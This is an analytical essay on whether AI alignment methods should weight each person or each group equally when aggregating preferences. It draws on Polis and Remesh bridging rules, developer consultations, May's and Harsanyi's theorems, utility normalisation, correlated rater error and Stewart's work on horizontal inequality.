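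The organisers expected more people from one side than the other and didn't want to turn anyone away to even out the numbers. Participants also had to trust that the other side couldn't tilt the results. The team therefore used what it calls "equal power metrics", which don't depend on how many people each group sends. One was the lowest approval rate. Another gave a statement one point for each first place in a participant's ranking, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on. The team averaged these points within each group and then across the groups, which is the group-level formula.

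About 120 people took part in the final joint dialogue. It produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% approval in every group. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" came first, with at least 92%. Five messages to residents of the region had minimum approval ranging from 84%, for a call to end "occupation and settlement expansion", to 96%, for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

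These figures describe people who had already chosen to work for peace, and the general population might have voted very differently. The argument for counting the groups equally is also unusually strong here, because a joint statement is worth little unless each side accepts it, however many people each side sent. Chatbot users who differ in age or religion are not negotiating a joint statement, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

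### Why the two rules can disagree

The Polis and Remesh rules both favour broad support but define it differently. Blair and colleagues show this with an example of 100 voters, split into groups of 70 and 30, and two statements that each have 60 approvals.

| | Equal numbers | Equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the group of 70 | 30 (43%) | 42 (60%) |
| Approvals in the group of 30 | 30 (100%) | 18 (60%) |
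| Product of the rates (Polis) | 3/7 × 1 = 0.43 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Lowest rate (Remesh) | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The product rule prefers the statement with 30 approvals from each group, while the minimum rule prefers the one with 60% approval in each. To see why, let x be the number of approvals in the larger group and y the number in the smaller. Leaving out the smoothing, the product is

(x/70) × (y/30) = xy / 2,100

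The group sizes affect the score only through the 2,100, which is the same for every statement, so the ranking depends on x times y. This product is the number of ways to pair an approver from one group with an approver from the other, which is 900 for the first statement and 756 for the second. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so with 60 approvals in total, the score is highest when 30 come from each group. The minimum rule instead scores a statement by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. With the same 60 approvals, that score is highest when both rates are 60%, because any other split puts one group below 60%.

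Blair and colleagues call the first ideal connectivity and the second proportionality. Connectivity gives an odd result in this example. Because Polis weights the two groups equally, it would rank first a statement that 40 of the 70 people in the larger group don't support. If each group's rate is raised to the power of its population share (0.7 and 0.3) before multiplying, that statement scores 0.55 and the statement with equal rates scores 0.60, so the statement with equal rates ranks first.

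The product rule also depends on how the people who don't approve are distributed among the groups. If the same 100 people formed two groups of 50, with 30 approvals in each, the score would be 0.36 instead of 0.43, although the number of approvals from each group is unchanged. The score is lower because the 40 people who don't approve are now spread over both groups instead of all being in one. Blair and colleagues note that some voting theorists take the opposite view, that a large, united group of dissatisfied people should be able to block a proposal.

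### What a small group's near-veto achieves and blocks

Under both rules, a large group can't get a statement to the top by itself. In the Anthropic exercise, neither supporters of collective welfare nor supporters of individual liberty could write their priority into the constitution over the other group's objections. Among the peacebuilders, a side that sent fewer people couldn't be outvoted.

Looking for agreement across groups favors vague statements. Konya and colleagues, writing about the peacebuilders, say that such agreement is easier to find on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on specific ones. The public constitution has several examples, including "Choose the response that is most acceptable" and "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". Hardly anyone would vote against these, but they give little guidance when people disagree about what is acceptable. Specific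 statements can still pass, as the call to end settlement expansion did.

Blocking a statement also doesn't settle the question it was about. Users will ask an AI system about liberty and the common good even if the public hasn't agreed on a principle, and the system's response will depend on its other principles and the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues say they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. A near-veto can therefore protect a small group from a larger one while leaving the developer with more control over the most contested questions.

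Only groups that the procedure recognises have this power. Fifty people with distinctive views who were placed in the Polis group of 708 could lower its approval rate by at most seven percentage points, whereas in a group of their own they could have blocked almost any statement. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and Blair and colleagues propose averaging over many divisions of the population for this reason.

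Adding more groups creates the opposite problem, because a good statement can fail on one group's low figure, which may be a wrong prediction. The peacebuilding team therefore gave statements a second way to pass the early rounds, using a method from Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to posts. This method estimates from the votes how far each person and each statement leans to one side, and measures how much approval a statement has beyond what those leanings explain.

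### What AI developers have done since 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a consultation about the Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A model told to follow the Spec ranked the same answers and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The researchers then looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to preferences "shared across the crowd", and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

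The report describes no weighting by group, so the process was closer to counting people than counting groups. But it didn't give everyone in the world an equal vote, because about a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people, and participants who ranked more prompts supplied more of the data. OpenAI left disagreements among participants to future research and raised the possibility of several default behaviours for people with different values.

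*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same study to build lists of criteria for judging answers. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In the full list, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average gets a weight of 10, and so does one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10. Each participant who added a criterion was the only person to rate it, so participants who added criteria could have far more influence than those who only rated the criteria provided.

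A shorter list keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and for not conflicting with one another. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this list "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool". Bridging is supposed to reduce this risk. Averaging people's ratings can lead to adopting a criterion that a minority strongly opposes, whereas a bridging score might have left the list with no criterion on that point.

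Anthropic's recent work doesn't use group votes either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and reported the results as shares of people. Job loss was the most common fear about AI, at 64%. It was also the most common in every state, so it would still rank first if each state counted equally.

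Newer consultation methods may make it harder to tell how much each person counts. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that deliberate about policy on behalf of individual people. The agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence, so people with one agent each can still have an unequal say. In a study with 746 participants, people preferred this process to giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves.

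## What is the case for giving every person equal weight?

Giving people an unequal say is a fault only if they ought to have an equal one. The oldest argument for an equal say appeals to the moral standing of persons. Formal arguments followed in the 1950s, when the mathematician Kenneth May derived a rule for voting and the economist John Harsanyi derived one for averaging, each from a short list of conditions.

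### Equal moral standing

John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill thought the goal of the greatest happiness would be meaningless without it. He held that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them. A gain of 0.1 for a member of the group of 900 is therefore worth as much as the same gain for a member of the group of 10, whereas the group-level rule values the gain in the smaller group 90 times as highly.

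According to *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009), commentators often read the dictum as only a reminder to leave nobody out of the calculation. A group-level rule passes that test because it gives everyone some weight, but it violates "nobody for more than one". The dictum doesn't protect anyone from losing. In the running example, option A wins under the person-level rule even though it gives the smallest group a score of only 0.2.

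The US Supreme Court gave the idea a legal form in 1964, in a case about Alabama's state legislature. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres" (National Constitution Center, *Reynolds v. Sims (1964)*) and called the rights at stake "individual and personal in nature" (American Institute in Taiwan, *Reynolds v. Sims (1964)*). The ruling required states to apportion the seats in both chambers substantially by population. Its headnotes extend equal representation to citizens of all places as well as all races (*Reynolds v Sims*).

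The obvious counterexample was the US Senate. The Rose Institute's *Reynolds v. Sims (1964)* explains that the Court refused to let states copy it because the political needs behind the Senate were unique to the federal union. The ruling doesn't bind AI developers, but its reasoning is useful. Equal votes for states came out of a particular bargain between them, and a developer who sorts users by age or religion can't point to any such bargain.

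Bentham's dictum concerns welfare and *Reynolds* concerns political power, and people can have a claim to one without the other. Young children, for example, can't vote, but their happiness counts. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* defends equal political power as a matter of fairness, whether or not democracy tends to produce good government. Some people may still lose every time even when everyone has equal power on each decision, and Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule can therefore conflict with political equality.

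### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, A and B. Each voter prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, and the result is A, B or a tie. May proved that simple majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions. For each condition, Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives an example of a rule that breaks it but meets the other three.

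| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Every pattern of votes gives exactly one result | Majority voting that adopts both options after a tie |
| Egalitarian | The result stays the same if voters swap votes | Majority voting in which one person's vote counts twice |
| Neutral | If every voter switches sides, so does the result | A two-thirds majority for A, with B winning otherwise |
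| Positively responsive | If A is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards A, A wins | Unanimity, with a tie in all other cases |

The proof starts from the egalitarian condition, also called anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the numbers are equal. If every voter switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must stay the same, but neutrality requires it to switch too. Only a tie satisfies both requirements. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for A then makes A win, and further votes for A can't undo that. The same holds for B.

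A group-level version of voting scores each vote for A as 1 and each vote for B as −1, averages the votes in each group, and then averages the groups. If all 900 people in the largest group vote for A and the 100 people in the other two groups vote for B, the score is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, and B wins. This rule is decisive, neutral and positively responsive, and fails only the egalitarian condition.

May's theorem therefore gives somebody who already rejects anonymity no reason to accept it, but it does show that the dispute is about anonymity. Supporters of group votes can reject rules that favour one option or ignore changes of mind, but they have to defend what May called favouring "one individual over another".

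The theorem also covers only two options. In a passage that Hansen quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that with three or more options, many rules meet all the conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks, as the Borda score does. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with majorities preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. These difficulties leave open which voting rule to use, but every rule on Arrow's list treats voters alike.

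A bigger limitation for AI is that votes record which option people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose 51 people each gain 0.1 units of welfare from option A and 49 people each lose 0.5. A majority vote picks A, although it lowers average welfare by 0.194. Giving people equal votes and giving their welfare equal weight can therefore lead to different choices, even when groups play no role, so a developer who averages reward scores needs to justify averaging.

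### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi supplied one in 1953. Imagine an observer who compares possible societies without knowing which of the N people in them they will be, and who has the same chance of being each. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the observer multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results:

V(a) = Σ_i (1/N) × u_i(a)

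where u_i(a) is the utility of option a for person i. This is the person-level mean. In 1955 Harsanyi wrote that it follows "without any additional ethical postulates", in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*.

Harsanyi's observer has to take on the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, contrasts this with an earlier argument by the economist William Vickrey, whose observer doesn't know their own income but keeps their own preferences. Harsanyi's version suits AI better. An atheist who imagines being a Muslim asking a chatbot for advice on fasting for Ramadan has to judge the advice as a believer would.

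To reach the group-level mean, the observer needs a different lottery, one that first picks a group, with equal chances for each, and then picks a member of that group. In the running example, this gives the observer a one in three chance of being in the group of 10, which contains 1% of the people.

These odds are hard to justify. The observer knows everything about the society except which place in it will be theirs, so they know that 900 of the 1,000 places are in one group and have no reason to put the chance of landing there at a third. The odds also depend on how people are grouped. If the group of 900 splits into two congregations, the chance of landing in the group of 10 falls from a third to a quarter, even though nobody's life has changed.

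A defender of group votes could answer that equal chances for persons are no better founded than equal chances for groups. Mongin criticises the step from "the observer doesn't know who they will be" to "the observer has an equal chance of being anyone". This step relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities under complete ignorance. One well-known problem with the principle is that its answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. If 1,000 people belong to three groups, listing the people gives each person a chance of 1/1,000, while listing the groups gives each group a chance of a third. The philosopher John Rawls concluded that the observer shouldn't use probabilities at all. Mongin keeps probabilities but lets observers disagree about them, so each observer arrives at their own weighted sum, and the weights may not be equal.

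So the observer's ignorance alone doesn't settle whether to list persons or groups. The better reason for listing persons is that the observer will live somebody's life, and groups don't have lives. Harsanyi's argument depends on this moral premise about who counts.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities in another way, without an observer. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the argument with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale from 0 (coconut) to 1 (banana), an apple has utility a for Ann and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. If both getting bananas has a moral value of 1 and both getting coconuts has a moral value of 0, the problem is to find the moral value, x, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

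Ann and Bob could face either of two coin tosses. In the first, they either both get the fruit just described or both get coconuts. In the second, one of them, chosen by the coin, gets that fruit and the other gets a coconut. Ann has the same chances in both tosses, and so does Bob. Harsanyi's key premise, ex ante Pareto, is that two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for everyone, so the two tosses have the same value.

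The first toss is worth x/2. For the second, let w be the moral value of Ann getting a banana while Bob gets a coconut, and v the value of the reverse. An apple is as good for Ann as a probability a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. So giving only Ann her fruit is worth a × w, and giving only Bob his is worth s × v. Setting the two tosses equal gives

x = w × a + v × s

which is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. The same reasoning extends to any number of people.

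The theorem doesn't require w to equal v. The group-level rule is also a weighted sum of individual utilities, and it satisfies every premise. The theorem does rule out anything that isn't a weighted sum, such as a max-min rule or the product that Polis uses, if the scores in them are utilities. People who favour such rules have to reject a premise, and some philosophers and economists do reject ex ante Pareto or part of expected utility theory.

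Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This is anonymity applied to welfare instead of votes. May's theorem and both of Harsanyi's arguments therefore depend on the same moral claim, and anyone who accepts it has to give up group weights.

Giving everyone equal weight doesn't settle how much to favour the worst-off. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that utility in Harsanyi's sense may not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with a well-being of 5 each have a total utility of 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have a total of 3.2. Adding up utilities therefore favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both cases.

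### When some people have more at stake

When a decision matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, giving them all the same vote can seem perverse. In 2010 Brighouse and Fleurbaey argued that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. They treat equal votes as the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are in a general election. Strong feelings alone don't count as stakes in their sense, so a person who is outraged by what strangers ask a chatbot doesn't get extra power for it.

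Weighting by stakes departs from one person one vote but doesn't lead to one group one vote. Deaf users have a lot at stake in how an AI system writes captions, but no more than anyone else in how it explains tax returns. A rule that counts deaf and hearing people as two groups would give deaf users the same extra weight on both questions. It would also give no extra weight to a hearing parent who relies on the captions to watch films with a deaf child. Weighting by stakes gets all these cases right because it depends on how much each person has at stake in each question.

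In the running example, suppose everyone votes for the option their group prefers, so that A leads by 900 votes to 100. If each member of the two smaller groups has k times as much at stake as a member of the largest, and votes are weighted by stakes, B wins when k is above 9. Whether B should win depends on the facts about the decision, but the group-level rule makes B win regardless of those facts.

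If a developer averages reward scores instead of votes, the scores may already reflect the stakes. If A is chosen over B, each member of the smallest group loses 0.5 and each member of the largest gains 0.2. If those scores are comparable across people, averaging over people already counts each loss two and a half times as much as each gain, and multiplying by stakes would count the stakes twice. The objection about stakes therefore applies to votes, and to methods such as ordinary RLHF that record only which answer a rater chose.

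It is hard to measure how much each person has at stake. People have a reason to exaggerate their stakes, and a developer who estimates them can skew the result. Even supporters of unequal votes disagree about the formula. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes and another proposal, and defend their own criterion. Equal votes are harder to defend for a rule about captions than for the general behaviour of a chatbot that people use for everything. For general behaviour they are a sensible default, since one person's high stakes on one topic tend to be offset by somebody else's on another.

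### Equal weight on which scale?

To average people's utilities with equal weights, a developer first has to put them on a common scale. People's choices don't provide one, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves their preferences unchanged. A common answer is to rescale everyone's utilities by the same method, but the method can matter more than the weights.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* illustrates this with an imaginary AI that rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance and then maximises the sum. One person gives a single option a utility of 1 and all the others 0. With K options, the standard deviation is about 1/√K, so dividing by it stretches the gap between this person's best and worst options from 1 to about √K. A more ordinary person gives half the options a 1 and the other half a 0. Their standard deviation is 1/2,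 so their gap becomes 2.

With a million options, the gaps are 1,000 and 2, so the person with the concentrated function outvotes almost 500 ordinary people who rank that one option among the worst. Outvoting 8 billion people would take about 2.6 × 10^20 options. According to the essay, a very powerful AI might have that many, because it could choose among all the possible designs for a successor.

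*Best utility normalisation method to date?* discusses scaling each person's utilities by the distance between their best option and a random one. The idea is appealing, but "random" is not well defined. A simpler method gives everyone's best option a 1 and their worst a 0. The table compares the three methods for a million options, assuming the random choice is equally likely to be any of them.

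| Method of rescaling | Gap for the concentrated function | Gap for the ordinary function | Ordinary people needed to balance it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best to worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal variance | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Best to random | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

All three methods are meant to treat people equally. Scaling from best to worst looks the most reasonable here, but it can also give odd results. Suppose two people would gain equally from longer answers, and one of them would also suffer badly from being insulted. Including an insulting answer among the options widens that person's range, so their wish for longer answers gets less weight, even if the AI would never insult anybody.

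The problem also affects actual reward models. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard model of noisy choice, in which a parameter β measures how reliably a person picks what they prefer. Choices reveal only β times the difference in utility between the options. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, a rater who picks A over B 99% of the time gets a score gap of 4.6, and a rater who picks A 60% of the time gets a gap of 0.4. If a developer fits a separate reward model to each rater and averages the scores, the first rater counts about eleven times as much as the second. The first rater may care more about the answer, or may have read both answers more carefully.

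Some economists think that real comparisons of well-being between people are possible. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's proposed unit, the smallest perceptible increase in happiness. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that, under this method, a person who notices finer differences gains more well-being from the same improvement. Harsanyi thought that anyone who makes rational and impartial choices has to act as if they could compare people's utilities, even when they have too few facts to do so objectively.

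None of this favours counting groups, because a group-level rule averages the same numbers inside each group and so still depends on whatever scale the developer chose. If the person with the concentrated utility function belonged to the group of 10, a group-level rule would magnify the problem. Plain votes avoid it by giving everyone one unit of influence per decision, but they also count a mild preference as much as a desperate one.

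### When ratings are evidence

The arguments so far apply when a rating expresses what a person wants or what would be good for them. Sometimes a rating is better understood as testimony about a fact. If a developer asks raters whether a summary is accurate, they are all trying to answer the same question, and the best weights bring the average rating closest to the truth.

Suppose the truth is a number θ, and each person's rating is θ plus an error with mean zero and variance σ². Errors in different groups are independent, but any two members of the same group have errors with correlation ρ, perhaps because they read the same newspapers. The variance of the average rating in a group of n people is

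(1/n²) × [n × σ² + n(n − 1) × ρσ²] = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The first term in the bracket comes from each person's own error, and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people who share part of theirs. The most accurate way to combine independent, unbiased estimates is to weight each by one over its variance, so a group's weight should be proportional to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the group's weight is n, as under the person-level rule. If ρ is 1, every member repeats the same error and the group's weight is 1, as under the group-level rule. For values in between, the weight never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the group is.

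| Group size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 | 90.1 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 90 | 90 | 47.6 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1 brings the weights close to one group one vote. If the scores in the running example were estimates of how good each option is for everyone, A would get 0.520 and B would win with 0.622. B wins whenever ρ is above about 0.016. Treating ratings as evidence therefore gives a serious argument for something like group votes, at least when the groups do share sources of error. Wu and colleagues' finding that equal weights have a slight advantage in forecasting national opinion also concerns accuracy, so it belongs with this argument.

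The argument doesn't carry over to interests. If 900 witnesses repeat one rumour, the last 899 add almost nothing to what the first one told us, but if 900 people suffer the same harm for the same reason, there are 900 harms. Ratings used as evidence are imperfect copies of the target, θ. When we aggregate interests, the target is the average of everyone's welfare, so each person's welfare is part of it. If a developer knew all 1,000 scores, the person-level mean would be exactly right however correlated the scores were. Similarity within a group affects how many members the developer needs to ask, but not how much the group's answer should count.

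Correlation within a large group is a reason to discount its testimony when members share an error, but it can be a reason to give the group's delegate more votes when they share an interest. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, studied assemblies in which each group sends one delegate and asked which weights would give every individual the same influence. If all voters' preferences are independent, a delegate's weight should be proportional to the square root of the group's size. As preferences divide along group lines, the appropriate weight quickly becomes proportional to the size itself.

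In practice, developers often don't know which kind of rating they have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current methods confuse judgments about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. A rater told to pick the less harmful answer may personally prefer the other one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that people's reported preferences, once combined, may not reflect their welfare, what they value or what is morally acceptable. Developers could better separate judgments from preferences by asking whether an answer is accurate, whether it meets a stated standard and whether the rater would want to receive it, each as its own question. They could then allow for correlated errors on the accuracy question and count each person once on the last question.

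Moral opinions are harder to classify, because somebody who rates an answer about euthanasia may be reporting what they want for themselves or trying to say what is right. If moral questions have correct answers, people who learned their morality from the same teachers may share the same mistakes, and the formula would discount their opinions. But nobody can measure those mistakes without already knowing the answers, so a developer who applied the discount would have to guess ρ. People also have a claim to a say in how a system treats them, regardless of how reliable their moral judgments are.

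Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate standards for its role, such as what a good assistant should do, rather than have their preferences averaged. The negotiators still need a rule for settling disagreements. If they vote, they have to choose whether each person or each group gets one vote.

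## Does inequality between groups matter beyond inequality between persons?

A rule that counts every person once ignores group membership, so it rates two societies with the same scores equally, even if all the low scores in one of them belong to members of a single religion. Frances Stewart, a development economist at Oxford, calls inequality between groups such as religions, races and ethnic groups horizontal inequality, as distinct from vertical inequality, which is inequality among all persons regardless of group. Stewart argues that horizontal inequality does harm of its own. If so, developers have a reason to compare groups, but not necessarily a reason to give each group the same vote.

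### Stewart's case

In *Horizontal Inequalities* (2004), Stewart criticised development economists for focusing on individuals and neglecting groups. Besides income, her *Horizontal inequalities and conflict* (2007) includes group differences in access to land, jobs, schools and health care, in posts in the cabinet and the army, and in cultural status, such as whose holidays the state recognises.

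On welfare, she argues that people care how their group is doing as well as how they are doing themselves. Stewart, Brown and Mancini (2010), in *Monitoring and measuring horizontal inequalities*, point out that a group can be part of a person's identity, so its failures hurt that person. The group's position also affects what members expect for themselves. Poor members of a poor group may think they will never escape poverty, and those who have done well may fear falling back into it. Stewart and her co-authors cite psychological research on African Americans in support. They expect the effect to be strongest where people can't easily leave the group and where others treat them differently because of it. They want a person's welfare function to include the group's relative position, but they leave the size of the effect to further research.

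A person-level rule can accommodate this argument, because the harm falls on individuals and lowers their scores. In practice the scores may not reflect the harm, because someone who compares two chatbot answers sees how the chatbot treats them but usually doesn't know how it treats other members of their religion.

The argument about justice starts from the fact that people rarely choose their groups. *What horizontal inequalities are and why they matter*, from the European think tank FEPS, notes that most people are born into their race, ethnicity or religion. Bad choices might explain why one person is poorer than their neighbour, but they much less plausibly explain why millions of people of one ethnicity are poorer than millions of another.

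Stewart's best-known argument is that horizontal inequality raises the risk of violence. Leaders who are shut out of power have a motive to organise a rebellion, and people whose group is poor have a motive to join it. The risk should therefore be highest when the same group is behind both politically and economically. The 2004 paper traces political disturbances to horizontal inequality in nine case studies: Uganda, Sri Lanka, South Africa, Northern Ireland, the Mexican state of Chiapas, Fiji, the United States, Malaysia and Brazil. In some of these cases, the government responded by reducing the inequality.

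South Africa is the clearest case. In 1980, income per head among black South Africans was 8% of the white level, the state spent 14 times as much on each white student as on each black student, and white politicians held every cabinet post. Peaceful protest failed, and an armed rebellion lasted from 1976 until the transfer of power in 1993. Black income per head was still about 12% of the white level in 2000, yet Stewart saw little danger of renewed conflict. This fits her hypothesis that economic inequality is less likely to cause violence when the poorer group holds political power.

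Because all nine countries had both inequality and unrest, the case studies show how one can lead to the other but not how often it does. Ethnic violence is rare. Stewart cites an estimate that only 0.01% of potential ethnic conflicts in Africa turned violent between 1960 and 1979, counting any two ethnic groups living side by side as a potential conflict. A comparison within Nigeria is more informative because it includes a peaceful place. In Calabar, the elites of two ethnic groups felt that a third group got more than its share of political posts and business opportunities, but ordinary people thought they were treated equally. No conflict broke out there. In neighbouring Warri, both elites and ordinary people felt disadvantaged, and the city has had repeated violent conflicts, according to Stewart and colleagues.

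Most decisions about a chatbot involve far less severe inequality than apartheid did, so the argument about conflict would matter more for an AI system that helped a government allocate jobs, land or public services. The arguments about welfare and justice apply more widely, including to gaps like those researchers have measured in how well AI models match the opinions of different European groups.

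### What each kind of measure misses

Suppose half the people in a society have a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, and that half of them are Hindu and half Muslim. In a separated society, one religion has all the high scores and the other all the low ones. In a mixed society, each religion has the same number of both. The power mean at p = −1, which gives extra weight to low scores, is the same in both:

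1 / (½ × 1/0.9 + ½ × 1/0.3) = 0.45

Changing the exponent wouldn't help. Swapping scores between people would turn the separated society into the mixed one, and anonymity requires that such swaps make no difference. Any measure that satisfies anonymity, including the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, therefore gives the two societies the same value.

Applying the power mean to each religion's average does separate them, but it has a different blind spot, which appears when we add a society in which everybody scores 0.6.

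| Society | Power mean over persons | Power mean over group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Separated: one group at 0.9, the other at 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mixed: both scores equally common in each group | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Equal: everybody at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Judged by group averages, the mixed society looks as good as the equal one, although half its people score only 0.3. A developer who relied on this measure would even prefer a society in which half of each group scored 1 and the other half 0.22, because each group's average would be 0.61.

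Stewart and colleagues compared inequality between individuals (vertical inequality) with inequality between religious groups (horizontal inequality) in 88 religiously diverse districts of Indonesia. For years of schooling, the correlation between the two was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the measures and the year. For income, in 154 districts, it was between 0.25 and 0.56. So inequality between individuals only weakly predicts inequality between religious groups.

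Group averages gave an equally incomplete picture in South Africa. Between 1996 and 2001, the average income gap between black and white people narrowed, as did the gap between rich black and rich white people, but the gap between poor black and poor white people widened. In Central Sulawesi, Indonesia, Muslims had higher child mortality than Christians among the worst-off 30% of each group, but slightly lower mortality among the rest.

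To find such patterns, Stewart and colleagues replace each group's ordinary average with a power mean and vary the exponent. With a low exponent, the comparison between groups depends mainly on their poorer members, and with a high one, on their richer members. The same change can fix the measure in the table. Taking the power mean at p = −1 inside each group, and then combining the groups' results with a lower exponent, say −3, gives 0.37 for the separated society, 0.45 for the mixed one and 0.60 for the equal one. Low scores now reduce the result wherever they occur, and reduce it somewhat more when they all fall in one group.

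Another approach splits total inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. The Theil index, a standard measure of inequality, is 0.131 in both the separated and the mixed society, but all of it lies between groups in the separated society and within groups in the mixed one. Stewart and colleagues call it highly misleading to report the between-group share as a measure of horizontal inequality. If incomes inside each group spread out while the group averages stay the same, the share falls even though the gap between the groups has not changed.

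### The dispute in health measurement

Health researchers argued about the same choice when deciding how to compare countries. In 1999 Murray, Gakidou and Frenk of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended measuring how health varies across individuals without first sorting them into social groups. They objected that comparing groups requires assuming in advance what causes ill health, and that it hides the variation inside groups. A study that compares people only by education, for instance, leaves out every difference in health unrelated to education.

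Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000), in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, answered that comparing groups doesn't stop anybody from looking inside them. They added that it helps researchers look for causes. Knowing only that some people live longer than others doesn't tell researchers where to look for the reason, but if people with little schooling die younger in country after country, researchers can ask what in those people's lives shortens them. They also argued that the needs of people with little power are politically easy to ignore when nobody publishes figures on them. They feared that the WHO would drop the subject of social inequalities in health, which few countries monitored routinely.

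In their reply, Murray, Gakidou and Frenk denied that they wanted to stop research on social inequalities. They wanted researchers to better describe the full distribution of healthy life expectancy, and then test how much of it income, education and occupation explained. The worse health of poor people would show up in the results. They also agreed that comparing small geographical areas, which they favoured, was a kind of group comparison.

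By this point the two sides disagreed more about what to measure first than about what to find out. Asada (2010), in *A Summary Measure of Health Inequalities for a Pay-for-Population Health Performance System*, combines the two approaches by measuring overall inequality between individuals and then breaking it down by attributes such as income and race. According to *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*, a WHO initiative of 1995 to 1998 aimed to reduce differences between groups, while WHO researchers between 1998 and 2003 emphasised differences between individuals. The WHO later recommended reporting health indicators by group, as *Inequalities in health* explains.

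Asada's approach, which looks at the overall distribution before breaking it down by group, would suit an AI developer who has a score for each user. The overall distribution would show how many people the system serves badly, and the breakdown would show who they are. A breakdown by one attribute at a time could still miss people defined by a combination of attributes, such as the older Roma women FEPS mentions.

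Braveman and colleagues' political argument also applies. If a company publishes only an average over all its users, members of a badly served group may each assume their bad experience was a one-off. But a company can publish a group's results without giving the group a vote.

### Is a gap between groups unfair in itself?

Temkin's *Inequality* (2001) distinguishes instrumental egalitarians, who value equality only for its effects, such as less suffering or more freedom, from non-instrumental egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself. Stewart's arguments about welfare and conflict are instrumental, so someone who sees nothing wrong with inequality in itself could accept them.

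Temkin, a non-instrumental egalitarian, thinks it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. If he gives one child a piece of candy and another two, the first will immediately complain that this is unfair. The complaint is about how one person fares compared with another, not about groups. In both the separated and the mixed society, everyone with a score of 0.3 is 0.6 below half the population. If nobody is to blame for their own score, each of them has the same complaint in either society.

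The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 2001 that comparing groups can reveal injustice that comparing individuals doesn't. She was concerned with social structures that leave some people with fewer options than others because of their social position. One person's low income could have many causes. But when Native Americans as a group have the lowest incomes, the highest infant mortality and the least education in the United States, Young thinks we can conclude that its members probably suffer injustice.

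This gives us a reason to treat the separated society differently. In a small version with ten members of each religion, if chance alone had decided which ten people got the high scores, the probability that all ten would share a religion would be about 1 in 92,000. Something connected with religion must therefore be affecting the scores. In the mixed society, religion explains none of the difference in scores.

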